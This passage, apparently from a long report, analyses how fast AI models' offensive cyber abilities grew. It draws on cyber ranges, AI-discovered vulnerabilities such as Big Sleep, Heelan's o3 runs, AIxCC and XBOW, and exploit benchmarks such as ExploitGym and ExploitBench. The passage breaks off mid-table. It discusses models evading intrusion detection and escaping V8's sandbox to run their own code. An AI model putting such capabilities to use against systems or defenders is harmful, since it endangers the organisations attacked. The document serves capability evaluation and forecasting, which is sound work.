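Evasion, which means avoiding detection, is different. Both models succeeded about half the time, so there was plenty of room to improve, but GPT-6 Astra hardly did. This is strong evidence that the advance was uneven. It also matters for Zero Energy, where nobody was watching for intruders, because an attacker who breaks in more often but hides no better gains much less against a company with a good security team than against one without.

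The FrontierCyber results suggest that Irregular's predictions of difficulty were only partly right. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on easy, medium and hard challenges, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard ones than on medium ones. The predictions were more accurate for elite challenges, which neither model solved. GPT-6 Astra's odds of success rose about tenfold on easy challenges but only two- to threefold on medium and hard ones, so the size of the apparent jump depends heavily on the mix of challenges.

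### Progress between companies

A comparison between two OpenAI models can make the advance look more sudden than it was. Epoch AI collected earlier CyScenarioBench scores and confirmed with Irregular that results from different companies were comparable. With Irregular's later scores for the two OpenAI models added, they are:

| Model | Company | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 0% |
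| Muse Spark | Meta | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 29.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 36.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about three months earlier. Part of the rise from 27% to 59% was therefore OpenAI catching up. GPT-6 Astra's odds of success were nearly four times those of GPT-5.6 Sol, but about 2.5 times those of Mythos 5, the best earlier model.

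The best score rose from 29.2% in April to 36.7% in June and 59% in September. If the odds had kept growing after June at the same rate as between April and June, the September score would have been about 48%. GPT-6 Astra scored 11 points higher than that, a difference of roughly one of the ten scenarios. The scores are therefore compatible with steady, rapid growth from April onwards, though two months is a very short period for estimating a rate.

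CyScenarioBench can't show whether growth was slower before April. The two scores of zero are for Google and Meta models, so they don't show how well Anthropic's and OpenAI's earlier models would have done, and a zero can't show how close a model came to succeeding. GPT-5.2-Codex's complete failure on Irregular's multi-stage scenarios is just as hard to interpret.

### Which kinds of jump the ranges show

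There is clear evidence that models crossed thresholds. No model finished The Last Ones until April 2026, and none finished Cooling Tower until the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. On Zero Energy, two models succeeded every time against a network that an OpenAI model from July could not break into.

OpenAI's safety rules also depend on a threshold. OpenAI rates a model as Critical if, among other things, it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, one level below Critical, and Diario TI reports that it rates both Astra models as Critical. The Zero Energy result fits the definition of Critical closely. But Irregular found no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on "fully hardened targets", so whether the model meets the definition depends partly on how well protected a target must be to count as hardened.

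The ranges are weaker evidence that any model was above trend. UK AISI left its ranges out of its time-horizon estimates because it had only two. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, well above Opus 4.6's 16, but most of the difference came from three attempts. The main evidence that Mythos Preview was above trend comes from the much larger task sets behind AISI's time horizons and Epoch AI's index, of which The Last Ones is only one part.

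The average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose about three times as fast after February 2026 as before. This is some evidence that progress sped up, but a single hard step in the middle of the chain could account for much of the difference. The later CyScenarioBench scores make it unlikely that Mythos Preview was an isolated jump followed by a pause. The Zero Energy results can't show whether progress was gradual or sudden, because they cover only three models and go straight from 0% to 100% success.

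Zero Energy was also solved sooner than AISI expected. But a model finishing a range earlier than expected is weak evidence of sudden growth, especially if earlier results on the range showed no sign that a success was near. AISI could learn more by running Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the corrected version and recording how far each attempt gets. If the older models get most of the way to the goal, the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra will look more like the end of a gradual improvement.

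## Real vulnerabilities found by AI systems

A list of vulnerabilities found by AI systems can show that models became able to find real flaws, but it is much weaker evidence of how fast the models improved. Companies announce what their systems found, but rarely how many attempts failed or how many false reports their staff threw out. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities a real program contains, whereas the people who build a simulated network know what a complete attack looks like, so they can count failures as well as successes.

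False reports matter because flawed code is rare. Suppose a model flags 90% of flawed functions and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. On a test set in which half the functions are flawed, 90% of its warnings are correct. In a program where one function in a thousand is flawed, fewer than 1% are correct, so someone has to check about 110 warnings to find each real flaw.

*Understanding the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Detecting Security Vulnerabilities* (2023) tested 16 models on 5,000 code samples from balanced datasets, an easier kind of test, and found them only modestly effective.

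### The first finds of 2024

In August 2024, DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the semifinal of its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in five widely used programs, including the Linux kernel and the database engine SQLite. DARPA (2024) reports that nearly 40 systems together found 22 of the planted flaws and repaired 15. They also found one real bug in SQLite.

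That bug led Google's Big Sleep team to try its own system on SQLite, in search of something more serious. Big Sleep, Naptime's successor, used Gemini 1.5 Pro at the time. The team gave it recent changes to SQLite's code, with the programmers' descriptions, and asked it to look for related problems the changes had not fixed. People chose the program, removed trivial changes and wrote the instructions. The system then read the code, wrote test inputs and ran them until SQLite crashed.

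Google Project Zero (2024) explains that looking near a past flaw for a similar mistake is easier than an open-ended search, because the model has a definite idea to test. The blogger Willison (2024) called this a key insight when Google announced the discovery on 1 November.

The flaw was probably exploitable, but SQLite's developers fixed it on the day they received the report, before it appeared in an official release. The announcement describes one successful run and doesn't give the number of other runs that failed or raised false alarms.

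The team also tried *fuzzing*, an older method that sends a program huge numbers of varied inputs and watches for crashes. After 150 CPU-hours, the fuzzer had not found the flaw. But the team said this fuzzer was poorly suited to SQLite's text-based commands, and that the usual fuzzing setups had missed the flaw because they left out the relevant code or used an older version of it. The team thought a fuzzer built for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep.

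Google also used language models to improve fuzzing. A fuzzer needs a *fuzz target*, a small program that passes inputs to one part of the code, and parts without a target go untested. For OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing open-source software, models wrote new targets, fixed compilation errors, ran the targets and sorted through the crashes. Google (2024) reports that this uncovered 26 new vulnerabilities in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours.

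One vulnerability was in OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet relies on, and had probably been there for two decades. The Hacker News (2024) lists its severity as medium, at 4.3 out of 10. Google believes that no existing human-written fuzz target could have reached it. If so, the fuzzer had never tested the code containing the bug, and the bug's age doesn't mean it was hard to find.

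In this project, the models contributed programming more than security insight. They wrote fuzz targets that covered over 370,000 additional lines of code in 272 projects, and the fuzzer then found the flaws by running them. The 26 flaws came from a year and a half of work, while OSS-Fuzz as a whole had found over 11,000 in eight years, or about 1,400 a year. Google didn't report how many crashes turned out to be false alarms.

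### A hundred runs on the Linux kernel

Sean Heelan, a security researcher, published more informative data in May 2025 in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*. He tested OpenAI's o3 on a flaw he had found by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He gave the model about 3,300 lines of code that included the flaw, told it which type of flaw to look for, described how ksmbd works and asked it to report nothing rather than risk a false alarm. The model had no tools, so it could only read the code.

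Heelan repeated the test 100 times, tried two Claude models for comparison, and then gave o3 a larger part of the code.

| Model | Lines of code | Runs that found the known flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 3,300 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3,300 | 3 of 100 |
| o3 | 3,300 | 8 of 100 |
| o3 | 12,000 | 1 of 100 |

On the shorter code, o3 found no bug in 66 runs and made 8 correct reports and 28 false ones. These figures add up to 102, more than the number of runs, perhaps because some runs produced more than one report. Fewer than one in four of its reports were correct, even though the code contained a flaw of the type it was looking for.

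On the longer code, o3 did worse at finding the known flaw, but one of its reports described a similar flaw that Heelan had not known about and that an attacker could reach over a network. According to the report, the flaw could let an attacker run code in the kernel, although Heelan's post doesn't include a working exploit. He put the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50, so the discovery required many runs and an expert who could recognise the report worth pursuing. From that report, Heelan also learned that his own fix for the first flaw was incomplete.

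Heelan called o3 a leap forward in reasoning about code. His counts, which rose from 0 to 3 to 8 successes, are compatible with a smoother improvement, and the last step could be partly luck. If o3 and Sonnet 3.7 were equally good, o3 would still do at least this much better about one time in nine. There was a clearer change in whether the tool was worth using. Heelan wrote that, for the first time, the chance of a correct result was high enough to justify the effort of trying, though a gradual rise in the success rate could also have reached that point.

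### What a first discovery proves

A first discovery shows that a model can succeed, but it is almost no evidence of how often the model succeeds or what each success costs. Without Heelan's counts, we would know only that an AI model had found a zero-day in the Linux kernel, which would be equally true of a model that succeeds once in ten runs and one that succeeds once in ten thousand.

The date of a first discovery also depends on how many people are looking. If a model has a 1% chance of finding a flaw on each run, ten runs will find it about 10% of the time and 100 runs about 63% of the time. Increased interest among researchers could therefore lead to a first discovery even if the newest model were no better than the previous one.

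Many claims to be first are also narrow. Google Project Zero believed the SQLite flaw was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. Heelan believed his was the first publicly discussed case of a model finding a flaw that involves several connections sharing the same data. In July 2025, Walker (2025) claimed for Google in *A summer of security* that an AI agent had, for the first time, directly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw. All three claims may be true, but steady improvement would also produce three such firsts in less than nine months.

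The July case involved another SQLite flaw, which Google rated critical. According to Walker, only attackers knew about it, and Google's threat intelligence staff supplied information that led Big Sleep to it. The discovery was more useful than the one in 2024 because attackers might otherwise have used the flaw, but it is weaker evidence of the agent's skill because a flaw is easier to find when there is already reason to believe it exists.

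In August 2025, Google announced 20 more vulnerabilities found by Big Sleep. According to Slashdot, they included flaws in the video library FFmpeg and the image editor ImageMagick, and a medium-impact issue in the database Redis. Google withheld most details until developers could fix the flaws, so outsiders couldn't judge how serious they were. According to TechRadar's *Google's new AI-powered bug hunting tool finds major issues*, the agent found and reproduced each flaw by itself, but a human expert reviewed the findings before Google reported them, so the 20 include only those that passed review.

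### The AI Cyber Challenge final

DARPA's contest offers a better comparison over time, because its organisers knew how many flaws they had planted. In the final, in August 2025, seven systems ran unattended for about 143 hours. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives these results:

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
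| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

Some accounts give lower percentages for the final because DARPA at first counted 70 planted flaws. It later corrected the total to 63.

The odds of finding a planted flaw rose about tenfold in a year, but the semifinal and final used different flaws. To test how hard the final's flaws were, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran ordinary fuzzing on them, without a language model. It found 34 of the 63 flaws (54%), a higher share than the 37% found in the semifinal. This was under ideal conditions, since the fuzzer ran only on the parts of each program that contained planted flaws.

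The competing systems found 22 of the 29 flaws that fuzzing missed, which is a better measure of what language models added. Zhang and colleagues largely credit the models for this, because most teams had added little else to ordinary fuzzing. The models could read the source code, work out what format an input needed and satisfy conditions that random changes to an input would almost never meet. They helped most with Java programs, where fuzzing found only 4 of 23 flaws and the systems found another 14.

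Fifteen of the 22 were in challenges that showed the system which code had recently changed. Like Big Sleep and o3, these systems did well when someone had narrowed the search.

It is unclear how much of the year's improvement came from better models. DARPA raised each team's language-model credits from $5,000 to $50,000 and gave the finalists more control over their infrastructure. The teams also had a year to improve their systems. Trail of Bits, which came second, avoided the most advanced reasoning models because it believed that mid-range models were good enough for well-defined subtasks.

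Engineering failures also hid what some systems could do. Zhang and colleagues found that reliability explained most of the gap between the teams' scores. One project filled about a terabyte of disk space when compiled, which probably made two of the leading systems stop working. Another system ran out of memory and never recovered.

False reports were fairly uncommon because a system had to submit an input that triggered each flaw it claimed to have found. Most teams had more than 80% of these submissions judged valid, though Theori, which came third, had 62%. Repairs were less reliable, and for two teams fewer than a third were correct.

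The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, while Zhang and colleagues count 25, in ten projects. Every team found at least one. DARPA's announcement included no severity ratings because developers were still dealing with the reports.

DARPA put the average cost at $152 per task. The cost per distinct flaw was higher, because a task could be a single proof, repair or assessment, and several teams often found the same flaw. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives total spending as $359,000, of which $82,000 went to language models. That is about $5,000 for each of the 54 planted and 18 real flaws, including the cost of repairs.

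### XBOW at the top of HackerOne

In June 2025, XBOW announced that its AI system had ranked first on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to report vulnerabilities, often for payment. The newsletter The Donut (2025) reports that XBOW had submitted about 1,060 vulnerabilities in 90 days, including 54 of critical severity and 242 of high severity. The system searched real websites and services, with no planted flaws.

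Most of the reports already had an outcome when XBOW published its own breakdown:

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 130 |
| Accepted but not yet fixed | 303 |
| Duplicate of another report | 208 |
| For information only | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |

Of the 886 reports with an outcome, companies fixed or accepted 49%. Another 23% duplicated earlier reports, which still shows that the system could find real problems. The remaining 28% were classed as "informative" or "not applicable". These results are much better than Heelan's ratio of 1 to 50, but XBOW's staff had reviewed every report before submission to comply with HackerOne's rules on automated tools.

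In addition to the review, XBOW confirmed its findings with conventional software instead of asking a language model whether they were real, according to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, an NYU professor who works on the system, said he had given his audience good reasons "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability".

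XBOW's ranking is weaker evidence of skill than it sounds. HackerOne's leaderboard rewards the number of reports, weighted by importance, and XBOW submitted about 12 a day. A person who finds one very difficult flaw in three months could rank far below a system that finds hundreds of easy ones. CyberScoop reports that some critics thought XBOW had mostly collected low-impact bugs and would struggle with more complex ones. According to The Donut, fewer than a third of the submissions were high or critical severity, which partly supports the critics, but 54 were critical, so XBOW's finds were not all trivial.

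CyberScoop also reports a dispute about how independent the system was. XBOW's head of security said it operated with "no human input", but the company had built extra software to pick valuable targets from the hundreds of thousands on the platform. The ranking therefore measures the combined output of a model, validation software, target selection and a staff of reviewers. Companies and attackers care about that output, but the ranking doesn't show how much better the underlying model was than its predecessors.

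### The spike of spring 2026

The sharpest rise came after Project Glasswing's partners received Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Epoch AI counted high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities at 21 organisations that used the model to secure their software. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

This is strong evidence that something changed, but the number of flaws found depends on both how much people search and how good their tools are. Searching twice as much with a tool that finds 1.8 times as many flaws per dollar would produce the May figure, but so would searching 3.6 times as much with the old tool, if new flaws were as easy to find as earlier ones. Anthropic offered Glasswing's partners up to $100 million in credits, and Epoch notes that OpenAI's Daybreak programme added to the total investment.

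The AI Cyber Challenge gives a rough idea of how many flaws $100 million could pay to find without Mythos Preview. Dividing the final's whole cost by the 18 real flaws DARPA counted gives about $20,000 per flaw, so $100 million would pay for about 5,000. The real number would be lower because the easiest flaws are found first, the partners wanted serious ones, and they may not have spent all their credits. Even so, the money alone could plausibly have caused a large spike.

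A better tool also produces a temporary spike in discoveries when people first use it on old code. Suppose a company's software contains 200 old flaws and gains two new ones a month. If a new model can find 30% of the old flaws, a two-month search will find 60 of them, or 30 a month. After that, the count falls back towards the rate at which programmers introduce new flaws, even if the model keeps improving. Two high months are therefore too little evidence that the pace of discovery has permanently increased.

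The April count is harder to interpret than the May count. Partners received the model a week into April, and a vulnerability enters the public count only after someone records it, so some of the April increase may come from flaws the partners had found earlier by other means. Because of this recording delay, both counts also miss some of Mythos Preview's findings, and Epoch expects the totals to grow.

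The partners' accounts suggest the model helped. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered it as good as elite security researchers, although it didn't find entirely new classes of vulnerability. The cloud provider AWS said it was better than earlier models and found more ways to strengthen code that AWS had already tested heavily. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said AI models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) in less than three weeks. But it was describing leading models in general, including OpenAI's. Its account is therefore evidence that several models had become very useful, but not that Mythos Preview was far ahead.

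To measure how much Mythos Preview itself contributed, a company could give it and an older model the same code and budget, and have reviewers check both sets of reports without knowing which model wrote them. XBOW's comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to this test, and the 42% drop in missed vulnerabilities is a much smaller improvement than the spike suggests.

### How good earlier models already were

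Systems built before Mythos Preview were already finding many flaws. After the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA offered the finalists further prizes for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and Redis. DARPA paid $10,000 per flaw, $830,000 in total, so the prize money also helped drive this increase.

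Tyler Nighswander of Theori said of Mythos Preview, "This is the world that we've been living in for a while now." Theori sells a competing tool, so it has a commercial reason to play down the difference. Even so, the 83 flaws show that a well-built system could find real vulnerabilities in heavily used software before the spring spike.

According to Epoch, the startup AISLE said that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview.

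However, recognising a published flaw is much easier than discovering it. AISLE knew which flaws it was looking for, while a real search also has to cover all the code that contains no flaw. In Heelan's experiment, o3's hit rate fell from 8% to 1% when he gave it about four times as much code. Recognition is also weak evidence of skill unless the model avoids flagging sound code, because a model that called every function vulnerable would recognise every flaw.

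Supporters of small models can reply that the models are cheap enough to make up for this, because someone could split a program into short pieces and run a small model on each one many times. This would find more flaws, but each extra run would also produce more false reports for people to check.

The software library curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners on it before Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found issues at a more advanced level than the earlier tools had.

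Epoch concludes that those tools seem to have found everything that Mythos Preview would otherwise have found in curl. That is plausible, but human auditors had also spent years removing flaws from curl. If only one or two were left, a slightly better model and a vastly better one would have got almost the same result. The result is therefore good evidence that earlier methods worked well, but much weaker evidence that Mythos Preview was only slightly better.

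### The value of fewer false reports

One correct report out of five on curl is probably a better result than o3's rate on Heelan's shorter code, which was also about one in five. Heelan's code contained a flaw of the type he had asked for, while curl had very few flaws left, and any tool makes a larger share of false reports when there is less to find.

A rough calculation suggests that o3 would have raised about 20 false alarms in a single pass over curl, compared with Mythos Preview's four. This assumes that curl's 240,000 lines, the size Zhang and colleagues give, were split into pieces of 3,300 lines, and that o3 raised false alarms as often as it did for Heelan. The two tests used different code, instructions and tools, so the real improvement could be much larger or smaller than fivefold. Curl's maintainers did say there were few false alarms, and the internet company Cloudflare reported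 the same about its own tests.

Better checking that reduces false reports can greatly increase the number of flaws a company confirms and fixes, even if the model is no better at noticing them. If a team needs an hour to review each report, a ratio of 50 false reports to one real flaw means 51 hours of work per flaw. At curl's ratio of four to one, each flaw takes five hours. With 100 hours, the team would confirm about two flaws at the first ratio and 20 at the second.

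Epoch thinks most of Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery probably comes from this and from its better judgement of which flaws are serious. Epoch expects the same of Mythos 5, but was still waiting for reports from users.

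## Tests of exploit writing

Exploit writing is easier to score than finding flaws in unfamiliar code, because the tester gives the model a known flaw and checks whether the exploit works.

### GPT-4 and fifteen vulnerabilities

Fang, Bindu, Gupta and Kang, of the University of Illinois, published three early studies of this kind with colleagues in 2024. The first, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, tested models on 15 vulnerabilities in mock websites. GPT-4 exploited 11 of them within five attempts, GPT-3.5 exploited one, and eight open models exploited none.

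The second study, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, tested models and conventional scanners on 15 flaws in real software. Given the public description of each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 (87%). GPT-3.5, the open models and the two scanners exploited none. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one (7%). In the third study, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, a planning agent handed work to specialist agents. According to the paper's first version, the team exploited about half of 15 flaws within five attempts, without descriptions.

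The security researcher Chris Rohlf disputed the one-day result. He argued that the flaws were few and mostly simple, that working exploits for them were already public, and that the agent could search the web, so GPT-4 may only have adapted what it found. The paper also omits the prompts, which it says OpenAI asked the team not to publish, so outsiders could not check the result. The paper reports that eleven of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and that GPT-4 exploited nine of those. This makes memorised exploits an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out web search.

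Fifteen flaws are enough to show that GPT-4 was much better on this set than the other models tested. A model with a true success rate of 60% would have less than a 3% chance of exploiting 13 or more of them. But the study left out GPT-4's closest rivals, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so it included no models of intermediate ability. When Glazunov and Brand tested models with tools two months later, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about midway between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. Part of the apparent jump therefore came from the choice of models.

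The set was also easy. Kang's group later released CVE-Bench, which has 40 web applications with critical flaws. A model succeeds if it achieves any of eight outcomes, such as reading protected files or gaining extra privileges. Lee and Brumley (2026) report in *ExploitBench* that the best agents at first succeeded on up to 13% of CVE-Bench. These newer systems scored far lower on the larger set than GPT-4's 87% on the small one. GPT-4 probably crossed a threshold in 2024, because it could use tools well enough to carry out a simple attack from a description, but its 87% score is not good evidence that it could exploit most published flaws.

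Tests on web flaws are also weak evidence of how well AI can write harder exploits. Lee and Brumley point out that exploiting a web flaw often takes a single step, whereas taking over a browser takes a long series of steps.

### Crashes and stolen money

CyberGym, which has 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 software projects, requires less than a full exploit. The model gets the code and a description of the flaw, and it succeeds if it produces an input that crashes the flawed version but not the repaired one. Lee and Brumley give the top score in the benchmark's own paper as 20%. The scores below come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, as reported in *Section 3*, an unsigned online summary.

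| Date | Model | CyberGym score |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 83% |

The timing of the faster growth depends on which score is used for Opus 4.6. On the figures above, the odds of success grew by about 30% a month between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 and by about 55% a month between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Epoch AI uses a later score for Opus 4.6, from the system card for Opus 4.7, which is seven points higher at 74%. With that score, the odds grew faster between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 than between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, when they grew by about 30% a month.

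Later CyberGym scores barely rose. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* lists 81.8% for GPT-5.5, 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work. Epoch thinks the benchmark is essentially saturated. About 5% of its descriptions of flaws are too vague, and the instructions don't make clear that the model must use the flaw it was given. If any crash counted as a success, leading models would succeed at least 95% of the time.

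SCONE-Bench measures how much money a model can take, in simulation, from smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and transfer funds. The model must find a flaw in a contract and write an exploit for it. Xiao, Killian and colleagues built the original set from 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. On contracts attacked after the models' training data ended, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together produced exploits worth $4.6 million.

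*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's updated version, which has 12 contracts that were attacked in 2026. With eight attempts per contract, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next best model. The paper also reports that revenue doubled every 1.1 months for models before Opus 4.5 and has doubled every 0.7 months since.

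A doubling time of 0.7 months would mean an 85-fold rise in revenue in the four and a half months between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. This is much faster than the growth on any other measure of cyber capability, probably mainly because it is measured in dollars. Suppose eleven contracts hold $1 million each and a twelfth holds $20 million. A model that exploits the first eleven takes $11 million, and one that exploits all twelve takes $31 million, nearly three times as much for one more success. Newer models also took more money from the same flaw, which a count of successes would miss. But with only 12 contracts, the doubling time is weak evidence of how fast skill grew.

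### Complete exploits for Firefox

Anthropic's Firefox test shows a much larger difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview than CyberGym does. According to *Section 3*, Anthropic gave each model 50 categories of crash in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, which runs code from websites. The model had to turn a crash into an exploit that ran code of its choosing, and it earned half credit for a controlled crash. Each category had five trials, for 250 in all.

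Opus 4.6 succeeded at least partly in 15.2% of trials, and Mythos Preview did so in 84.0%. Mythos Preview achieved full code execution in 181 trials (72.4%).

Nearly all of the 181 successful runs exploited the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed those bugs, Mythos Preview's rate of full code execution fell to 4.4%. Its rate of full or partial success was still 85.2%, compared with 7.6% for Opus 4.6 and 12.0% for the smaller Sonnet 4.6.

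The size of the leap in complete exploits therefore depends heavily on two bugs. The leap in partial control does not, so the graded score is better evidence of a jump here than the all-or-nothing score. Mythos Preview could also turn four distinct bugs into code execution, while Opus 4.6 could do so with only one, and unreliably.

### ExploitGym and the effect of defences

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers many more programs. Of its 898 tasks, 520 come from ordinary applications and code libraries, 185 from V8 (the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome) and 193 from the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The model then has two hours and one attempt to run unauthorised code and recover a flag. A separate AI agent checks whether the exploit used the intended flaw.

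Wang and colleagues first turned off standard defences. They then repeated each model's successful tasks with the defences on.

| Model | Intended flaw, defences off | Intended flaw, defences on | Any flaw, defences off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 65 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 210 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 226 |

Among Anthropic's models, successful exploits increased from 15 with Opus 4.6 to 157 with Mythos Preview two months later, and the odds of success rose about twelvefold. The jump looks less abrupt when OpenAI's models are included. GPT-5.4 had already succeeded 54 times, and GPT-5.5 came fairly close to Mythos Preview's total. On the Linux kernel, GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview, with 22 successes to 12.

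The same progress looks steeper when the targets' defences are on. Mythos Preview exploited about three times as many flaws as GPT-5.4 with defences off, but 15 times as many with them on. On V8 alone, it beat GPT-5.5 by 38 to 27 with defences off and by 17 to 3 with them on. A tester who used only defended targets would have seen almost no successful exploits up to GPT-5.4, and then a sudden rise with Mythos Preview.

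The test conditions were not quite equal. Cheng and colleagues write that all models had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues say that Mythos Preview had an extra instruction file. Anthropic itself also ran the trials of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The extra file is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference in successes, but it could explain some of the smaller gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

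Extra time helped Claude Mythos Preview much more than Claude Opus 4.6. With six hours per task, Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, at roughly 15 exploits, while Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits well after two hours. The two-hour limit therefore understated the difference between them.

A model can also score low because it stops early. Opus 4.7, the successor to Opus 4.6, exploited only seven flaws. It often classified a flaw as unusable and stopped, spending an average of 14 minutes per task compared with 67 for Opus 4.6.

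### Climbing ExploitBench's ladder

ExploitGym gives no credit for partial progress, so it can't show how close a failed attempt came. Lee and Brumley designed ExploitBench to measure that progress. They took 41 fixed flaws in V8 and divided the path from each flaw to full control into 16 steps, which software checks. The model gets a description of the flaw and the code that fixed it, and has 300 turns.

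V8's defences stay on. One of them, the sandbox, is meant to keep damage to V8's own memory from spreading to the rest of the program. A model has to reach the flawed code, trigger the flaw, gain some control inside the sandbox, extend that control outside it, and then run its own code. All nine models reached the flawed code on at least 38 of the 41 flaws. The table shows how many flaws each model got further on, counting the best of three runs without hints.

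| Model | Triggered the flaw | Control inside the sandbox | Control outside the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
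| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |

The earlier columns show large differences between eight models that look equally incapable in the last column. Several of them had most of the early skills an exploit needs. This fits a gradual climb that an all-or-nothing score would hide.

Mythos Preview still has a clear lead when partial credit is counted. It gained control inside the sandbox, a lower rung than a complete exploit, on 35 flaws, compared with 16 for the next best model, and its odds of doing so were about nine times as high. If its 18 complete exploits had come from slightly better reliability on every rung, its lead on the lower rungs should have been small. A real difference in ability must therefore explain much of the gap.

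The sandbox was the hardest barrier. Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 gained control inside it a combined 38 times but never escaped. GPT-5.5 escaped on 2 of its 13 flaws, and Mythos Preview on 21 of its 35 (60%). The sandbox still stopped Mythos Preview on the other 14. Lee and Brumley write that Mythos Preview met no boundary at this point, but they are describing only the 21 flaws on which it escaped.

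The average number of rungs is also an imperfect scale. The Decoder reports an average of 9.90 out of 16 for Mythos Preview, with occasional hints, and 5.51 for GPT-5.5. Seven of the 16 rungs lie outside the sandbox, so a model that learns to escape it can gain many rungs at once, and its average can jump even when every rung gets partial credit.

ExploitBench can't fully settle whether models improved steadily, because Lee and Brumley tested nine models from a fairly short period. Cheng and colleagues report that, among the models they tested, only those from Opus 4.6 (February 2026) onward made any progress inside the sandbox. Mythos Preview was taking full control just two months later, so models reached the middle levels only slightly before the top one. Running Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and older models on the same flaws would show whether performance at the lower levels had been rising steadily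 since 2024.

Better elicitation changed how often models reached the intermediate stages of an exploit, but made little difference to how many exploits they completed. With reminders to keep going and submit partial work, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13. The same reminders cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's total from 16 to 8. In OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, GPT-5.5 completed one exploit, or two according to the later public leaderboard. Mythos Preview completed 21 when Cheng and colleagues combined its runs with and without reminders. Better elicitation might halve the gap between models at the intermediate stages.

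Lee and Brumley also doubt that a larger budget would have helped the other models much, because those models' failed runs didn't cluster at the 300-turn limit. That is reasonable evidence, although models can still do different amounts of reasoning per turn. Mythos Preview's runs cost $204 on average and GPT-5.5's cost $51, though some of that difference presumably reflects Anthropic's prices.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

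Less than four months after Lee and Brumley published ExploitBench, a model had a perfect score on it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 100% for that model and 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor. OpenAI worried that the models had seen the old vulnerabilities in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. These are OpenAI's scores for the two models, along with Irregular's results on FrontierCyber:

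| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Rise in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
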